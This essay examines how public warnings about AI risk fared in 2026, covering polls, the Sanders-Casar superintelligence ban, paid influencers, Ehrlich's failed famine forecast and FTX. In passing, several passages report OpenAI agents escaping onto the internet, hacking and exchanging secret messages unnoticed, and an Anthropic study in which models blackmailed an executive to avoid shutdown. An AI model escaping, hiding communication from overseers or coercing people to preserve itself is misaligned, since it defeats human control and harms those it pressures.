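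This method forces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if all six work. It also records which message people think would move them, without asking them to sign or send anything. Each theme has only three messages, so one weak message can lower its score a lot. A line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the whole mental health score. The winning theme had a weakness as well, because people in focus groups worried about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

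Less than a year later, in September 2026, Politico polled over 2,000 American adults. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, as Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. About 17% were almost certain that it could, and 48% wanted to pause development. Any reluctance to think about death had not stopped most people from accepting that AI could cause human extinction.

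However, Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation holds up better than their advice. They argued that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion because people remembered bombed cities. By the same reasoning, a frightening but abstract message about AI should become much more effective after a real event, such as the break-ins by AI models in summer 2026.

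In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to rate what they heard. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped, hacked others and engaged in deception, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small and this was not a randomised trial, but the order makes sense. Communicators may not have to choose between talking about jobs and talking about extinction if they can start with the first and move on to the second.

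### Worried, but about what else?

The Associated Press-NORC Center ran the best poll of the autumn, interviewing 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government goal, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

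This is strong evidence about opinion but weak evidence about salience, which Wiblin thinks the issue lacks. The poll asked people to rate several goals within AI policy, not to rank AI against rent, health care or immigration, and it is easy to tell an interviewer that something is extremely important. Seismic asked for such a ranking in June 2025, in a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But that was a year before the break-ins, so it doesn't show where AI ranked in late 2026.

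Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, appears in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). His main worry was a stream of self-driving trucks on the interstate. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control where it was all going. He is only one case, but a good example of someone who believes the message and sees no next step.

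Politicians were acting as though the issue might soon decide votes. Data centres featured in major midterm races. By late September, several likely 2028 presidential candidates had rushed out plans for AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed an order to speed up a state law on outside oversight of AI companies. Yet Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders still complaining that "candidates have got to start talking about it now", which suggests that voters had not yet forced them to.

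### The Sanders bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to pause AI development on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon's posts, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Sanders promised the same bill again the day after Coxon's posts, so the posts did not prompt the bill.

Sanders had been working up to it for months. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would have stopped construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. On 10 August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause and warning that he and his colleagues would act if they didn't. The September announcement cited the summer's break-ins, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto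 the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

Sanders and Casar unveiled the full Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules. Work on the most advanced systems would stop until the rules were ready, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy those systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

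The bill had long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on much milder rules, Fortune reported in *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026). President Trump also opposed a slowdown, and nothing since has suggested that the odds improved. According to Common Dreams, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, had introduced a gentler bill on 3 September that would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents. The weaker bill therefore had more obvious support from both parties.

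Coxon may still have helped. Several current employees of AI companies publicly endorsed the Sanders bill, and they may have found this easier after watching Coxon speak out and be heard. He was also a useful witness for Sanders. But the bill already existed, so at most he made it more prominent.

### Who changed the public's mind?

Some communicators probably deserve a little credit for the worry that pollsters found that September, but by then Americans had been hearing about the danger from many sources. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the summer's break-ins themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay asking the leading US companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed it. Only 26% of people in the Politico poll thought such warnings from AI leaders were a marketing stunt. If the public believes the people who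 build AI, an independent YouTuber who repeats the warning adds less than one would guess from the view count.

The size of the change is also uncertain. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from before the break-ins in which around 60% of people were already concerned about losing control of AI. Politico's figure of two thirds comes from a different question, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the change. Many more people may have become worried in 2026, or the same people may have become more worried.

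There is a decent argument that the communicators made a difference. A break-in at a software company could have passed for an ordinary security failure, but people had spent years explaining why an AI might work around its restrictions, so journalists and senators had an interpretation ready when one did. The influence is visible in Sanders's March bill, whose findings open with warnings from experts and industry leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton. Some of the executives who were warning about AI in 2026 had signed the same one-sentence statement as Hinton in 2023. This influence is slow and indirect, and counting viewer-minutes would not measure it.

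A funder who wanted a better answer could pay to promote the same video in 50 randomly chosen towns but not in 50 others, then poll residents of both groups six months later on how AI ranks among their worries. News coverage would reach all 100 towns equally, so any difference between the groups would come from the video.

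## How public advocacy does harm, and the replies

Even a perfect trial of a video's influence would not show whether viewers were right to believe it. 80,000 Hours warned in 2020 that a careless advocate can do harm. The message may be false, people may act on it in ways the advocate never wanted, or the public may stop trusting the advocate and everyone else working on the cause.

### The famine forecast

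Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. The book sold about two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* around twenty times.

Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, a small fraction of the deaths Ehrlich forecast. War and bad government caused many of the deaths that did occur. The world's population has since more than doubled, and food per person has risen. Ehrlich doubted that India would ever feed itself, but its wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, as farmers planted high-yielding varieties that the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed in Mexico.

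The error mattered because Ehrlich based policy proposals on it. He wanted the United States to stop sending food to countries he considered beyond saving. He also thought it should have helped India sterilise every man with three or more children, which he called "coercion in a good cause". In 1976 the Indian government sterilised more than six million men, many of them under duress. Ehrlich was not the main cause, and at most he made coercion more respectable. India had set family planning targets years earlier, and President Lyndon Johnson had pressed it to curb population growth while rationing food aid before Ehrlich's book came out.

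Paul and Anne Ehrlich, who wrote the book together, defended it in a 2009 essay. They said that its scenarios were illustrations. The book does label the scenarios that way, but it puts no such label on its opening lines. The Ehrlichs also said that they had underestimated how fast the new crops would spread, and that the book had made people take the environment seriously.

The common defence of failed warnings, that they can prevent the disasters they describe, doesn't help Ehrlich much, because Borlaug began his work in 1944 and India was importing his seed two years before Ehrlich published. Still, Borlaug shared the underlying worry. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said the new crops had only given humanity a breathing space in which to slow population growth. Ehrlich's concern was reasonable, but his forecast failed because he stated it with certainty and gave it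 a date.

Some AI communicators are taking the same risk. If nothing terrible has happened by 2031, opponents will quote Jacob Coxon's line about the end of the decade for years, even if the danger is real but comes later.

### Why confident people get the airtime

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts whom journalists consulted most were less accurate than their obscure colleagues. He thought the cause was a style of thinking. People who explain everything with one big idea make bold, simple forecasts, which suit television better than the qualified forecasts of people who draw on many ideas.

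This correlation doesn't show that fame makes anyone's judgement worse, but it means audiences shouldn't treat confidence or airtime as a sign of accuracy.

Quiet, accurate forecasters cannot settle the question of AI risk. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped to run, "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts who took part gave 3%. But the superforecasters also gave only about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Their skill at forecasting elections and wars did not carry over to the speed of AI progress, so their low extinction figure deserves less weight than their record suggests.

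Advocates who make online videos also face pressure to choose alarming titles. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot turned to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and then it reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

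*谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu about who manufactures anxiety about AI, describes what some retellings of Anthropic's blackmail research leave out. Two models blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, but the researchers had deliberately closed off nearly every legitimate way out. When they removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict over goals, the rate was zero. Repeating the 96% figure without these conditions misleads people, even though the figure is accurate.

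### Did the warnings speed AI up?

In February 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

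Altman was probably teasing a critic, but the charge has some merit. To persuade people that superintelligence is dangerous, a communicator first has to persuade them that it is possible, and some listeners will remember only that it is possible. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. In 2015 Altman said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing it, so someone other than Google should develop it first. They announced OpenAI in December. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI promising to be more careful, and raised early money from two of the AI safety movement's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn.

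So the warnings helped to start three of the leading companies, but that doesn't show how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a huge margin with a neural network running on gaming chips, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were soon competing to hire people who could do the same. In 2017 Google researchers who were trying to improve translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. None of this depended on Yudkowsky's writing. Without OpenAI, some other company would probably have trained a very large language model and sold access to it, perhaps a few years later.

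A few years could matter a lot to someone who thinks safety research is falling behind AI development. Yudkowsky himself has called the launch of OpenAI a disaster for humanity's chances. But the same writing also drew people into safety research, which might have been even smaller without it. Nobody can confidently estimate the net effect.

The charge is much weaker against someone starting out now. In 2010 a talk about superintelligence might have introduced an investor to the idea, but in 2026 investors have already heard of it.

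A newer version of the criticism is that the warnings serve as advertising. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI attract the press and impress investors. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, points out that SpaceX sold its shares to the public in June partly on the claim that the industry is close to AGI. But that claim is a promise of enormous power, which a company can make without mentioning extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study, offers a simpler account of the investment boom, in which ChatGPT impressed investors, their money sped up AI development, and the faster development made more people worry.

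Violence is a worse kind of unwanted response. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer blamed incendiary language from "doomers". The campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, suggests that the attack may have been foreseeable, because technical people had sounded the alarm before building a broad political movement that could give frightened people something to do.

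One attack can't establish how often warnings lead to violence, and an author isn't to blame for everything readers do. But a communicator who tells millions of people that a few named companies may kill their children should expect a few of those people to be unstable. Telling the audience plainly that violence is wrong and giving them a lawful next step takes almost no effort.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

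Many researchers who study discrimination, surveillance or working conditions think talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. This is partly a claim about psychology, so it can be tested.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and lost jobs. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but their concern about immediate harms did not fall. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones from the start.

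That is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but reading a few headlines once is different from years of news coverage. Critics also worry about institutions. Ministers have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so what they spend on one problem can leave less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, cites OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman AI as a sign that such fears already steer resources. Those grants would be a distraction only if OpenAI would otherwise have spent the money on present harms, which seems unlikely.

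Some people see no conflict between warning about extinction and addressing more urgent risks. Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and agreed in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that society should give more weight to serious risks that are more urgent.

Campaigners have also found that present harms win more support. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks such as human extinction, has itself campaigned on them. In February 2026 it launched its "Protect What's Human" campaign with a budget of up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The launch featured Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A month later the institute announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect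 reports of harm from AI.

### A gap between liberals and conservatives

Concern about a cause can also become politically divided. In September 2026 the polling company YouGov reported in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* that 61% of American liberals were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives the figure barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Conservatives had been slightly more concerned than liberals, but were now 17 points less concerned.

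In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a reader criticised the 2023 survey's wording as likely to bias the answers. The levels it reported may therefore be unreliable, but if the question stayed the same, its wording can't easily explain why one group's answers changed and the other's didn't.

Another YouGov poll, from 18 to 21 September, had a similar result. In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Yet in October 2025 the research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Clearer Thinking asked a broader question, which may explain the difference, or the partisan gap may have opened mostly in the past year.

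Communicators may have contributed to the partisan divide over AI. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), Engagious tested an argument that people should worry about AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. But voters also tend to take cues from their own party's leaders, and the Republican administration at the time wanted fast AI development. The polls don't show how much each of these contributed to the divide.

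The partisan gap is smaller on policy than on fear of catastrophe. Engagious found that people supported all six policies it tested, including a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's shared declaration on AI, published in March, drew support from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left. A law needs conservative votes, but conservatives can vote for it without expecting extinction, so the partisan gap in fear is a problem that may not prevent legislation.

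### Who is paying?

The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder published a video on 5 September 2026 about an offer she had received to promote the idea that AI will kill everyone. According to Huxiu, a lobbying firm that would not name its client offered her a high fee. The script specified which papers to cite, which warnings to repeat and how frightened to look. She turned the offer down, and said that people were paying for optimistic messages about AI in the same way. This is one person's account, and nobody can attribute the offer to a particular organisation without the client's name. But it gives viewers good reason to wonder whether other YouTubers who sound frightened of AI have been paid.

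Safety groups do pay creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration reached 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form mentions spending $100,000 a month. Hank Green, whose science channel SciShow ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned towards thinking it was silly to believe AI would kill everyone.

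The institute announced its "Protect What's Human" campaign publicly, but the advertisements are less straightforward. They show farmers, carpenters and parents, with the message that machines can't take pride in a day's work. Someone who liked them might feel misled on learning that the group paying for them also campaigns to prohibit superintelligence because it fears human extinction.

Industry's allies have been less open. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell concludes that over 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote articles about AI on X. Most of the articles were pro-industry, some attacked "doomers", and only three were cautious about AI. Most of the posts contained no disclosure. One disclosure named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen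 and Ben Horowitz. Dowdell inferred most of the payments from the posts' shortened links, which passed through a tracking address that a marketing firm called Urban Legend appears to use. Urban Legend declined to comment.

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), Tyler Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult or tying AI safety to the "woke left". He found that all nine spiked straight after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the industry funds. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX".

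Johnston's method can't show how much of the backlash was coordinated. He searched for accounts pushing these arguments, so he couldn't measure what share of all criticism came from people with ties to industry. Critics would also have replied to such a famous post without anyone organising them, and he found active critics with no known ties, including some on the left. Johnston has a side in the dispute too, because he leads the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies and publishes Model Republic.

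Some critics focused on people's associations. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, partly because its chief executive had supported open borders. The chief executive's position on immigration is irrelevant to whether METR's tests are good, but it could matter a great deal to a conservative deciding whom to trust.

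The safety side can no longer present itself as the underfunded one. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the industry's main political fund, started with over $100 million but received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by 6 November, safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million on the midterm elections and pro-industry groups had spent $27.9 million. It also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The backlash evidently hadn't made voters stop caring, although some may have been concerned about their electricity bills rather than AI's risks.

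### FTX

Longtermism lost public standing because one of its donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, committed fraud. William MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student, and encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away. Bankman-Fried founded FTX, became a billionaire and set up the Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million to longtermist and other projects by September 2022. MacAskill was one of the fund's unpaid advisers. That November, FTX customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

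By winter, journalists who had profiled MacAskill in August were asking whether his philosophy had excused Bankman-Fried's theft. Someone who believes the future is worth almost any sacrifice might persuade himself that stealing for it is right. MacAskill replied, correctly, that he had argued against such reasoning in *What We Owe the Future*. But *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned MacAskill and other leaders about his conduct several years before the collapse. MacAskill's written argument is a weaker defence if he failed to act on warnings about a friend.

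The damage was greater inside the movement than among the public. Most Americans had barely heard of effective altruism, so their opinion of it couldn't fall far. But about three in ten people in the movement told the research group Rethink Priorities that they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. The name also became an insult. Johnston noted that nearly four years later, during the backlash against Coxon, the White House shared a Pentagon post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

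Bankman-Fried's crimes are relevant to whether the public should trust the people who took his money and praised him. Most people judge an unfamiliar idea partly by who is promoting it, so the crimes may lead them to doubt that future people matter, even though the crimes have no bearing on whether that is true.

### Precautions

Ehrlich could have shown a wheat breeder what he wrote about India before he published it. A communicator should look for the reader most likely to find mistakes, usually someone outside their own circle, and pay for that person's time if necessary. This works for a book or a long video, but someone replying to the day's news on X will rarely have time for it, which is a good reason to post fewer forecasts there.

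Stating uncertainty reduces trust less than many communicators fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, and found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly. Vague verbal warnings that a figure might be wrong reduced it more. "I think there's a 10% chance, and here is what would change my mind" is therefore better than either "we are all going to die" or "some experts have concerns". It may still get fewer clicks, as Spartz's experience with titles suggests, so communicators who write this way have to accept a smaller audience in some weeks.

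Funding is the easiest problem to fix. US election rules do not require influencers to disclose payments from political groups, so disclosure is voluntary. Influencers can name the funder at the start of the video, say whether the funder saw the script, and publish a list of past grants. A creator who had done this before September 2026 would have had an answer ready when strangers began searching for who paid them. But disclosure did not protect MacAskill, whose links to Bankman-Fried were public. Communicators also need to ask where a donor's money comes from, listen to people who have worked with the donor, and be willing to turn the money down.
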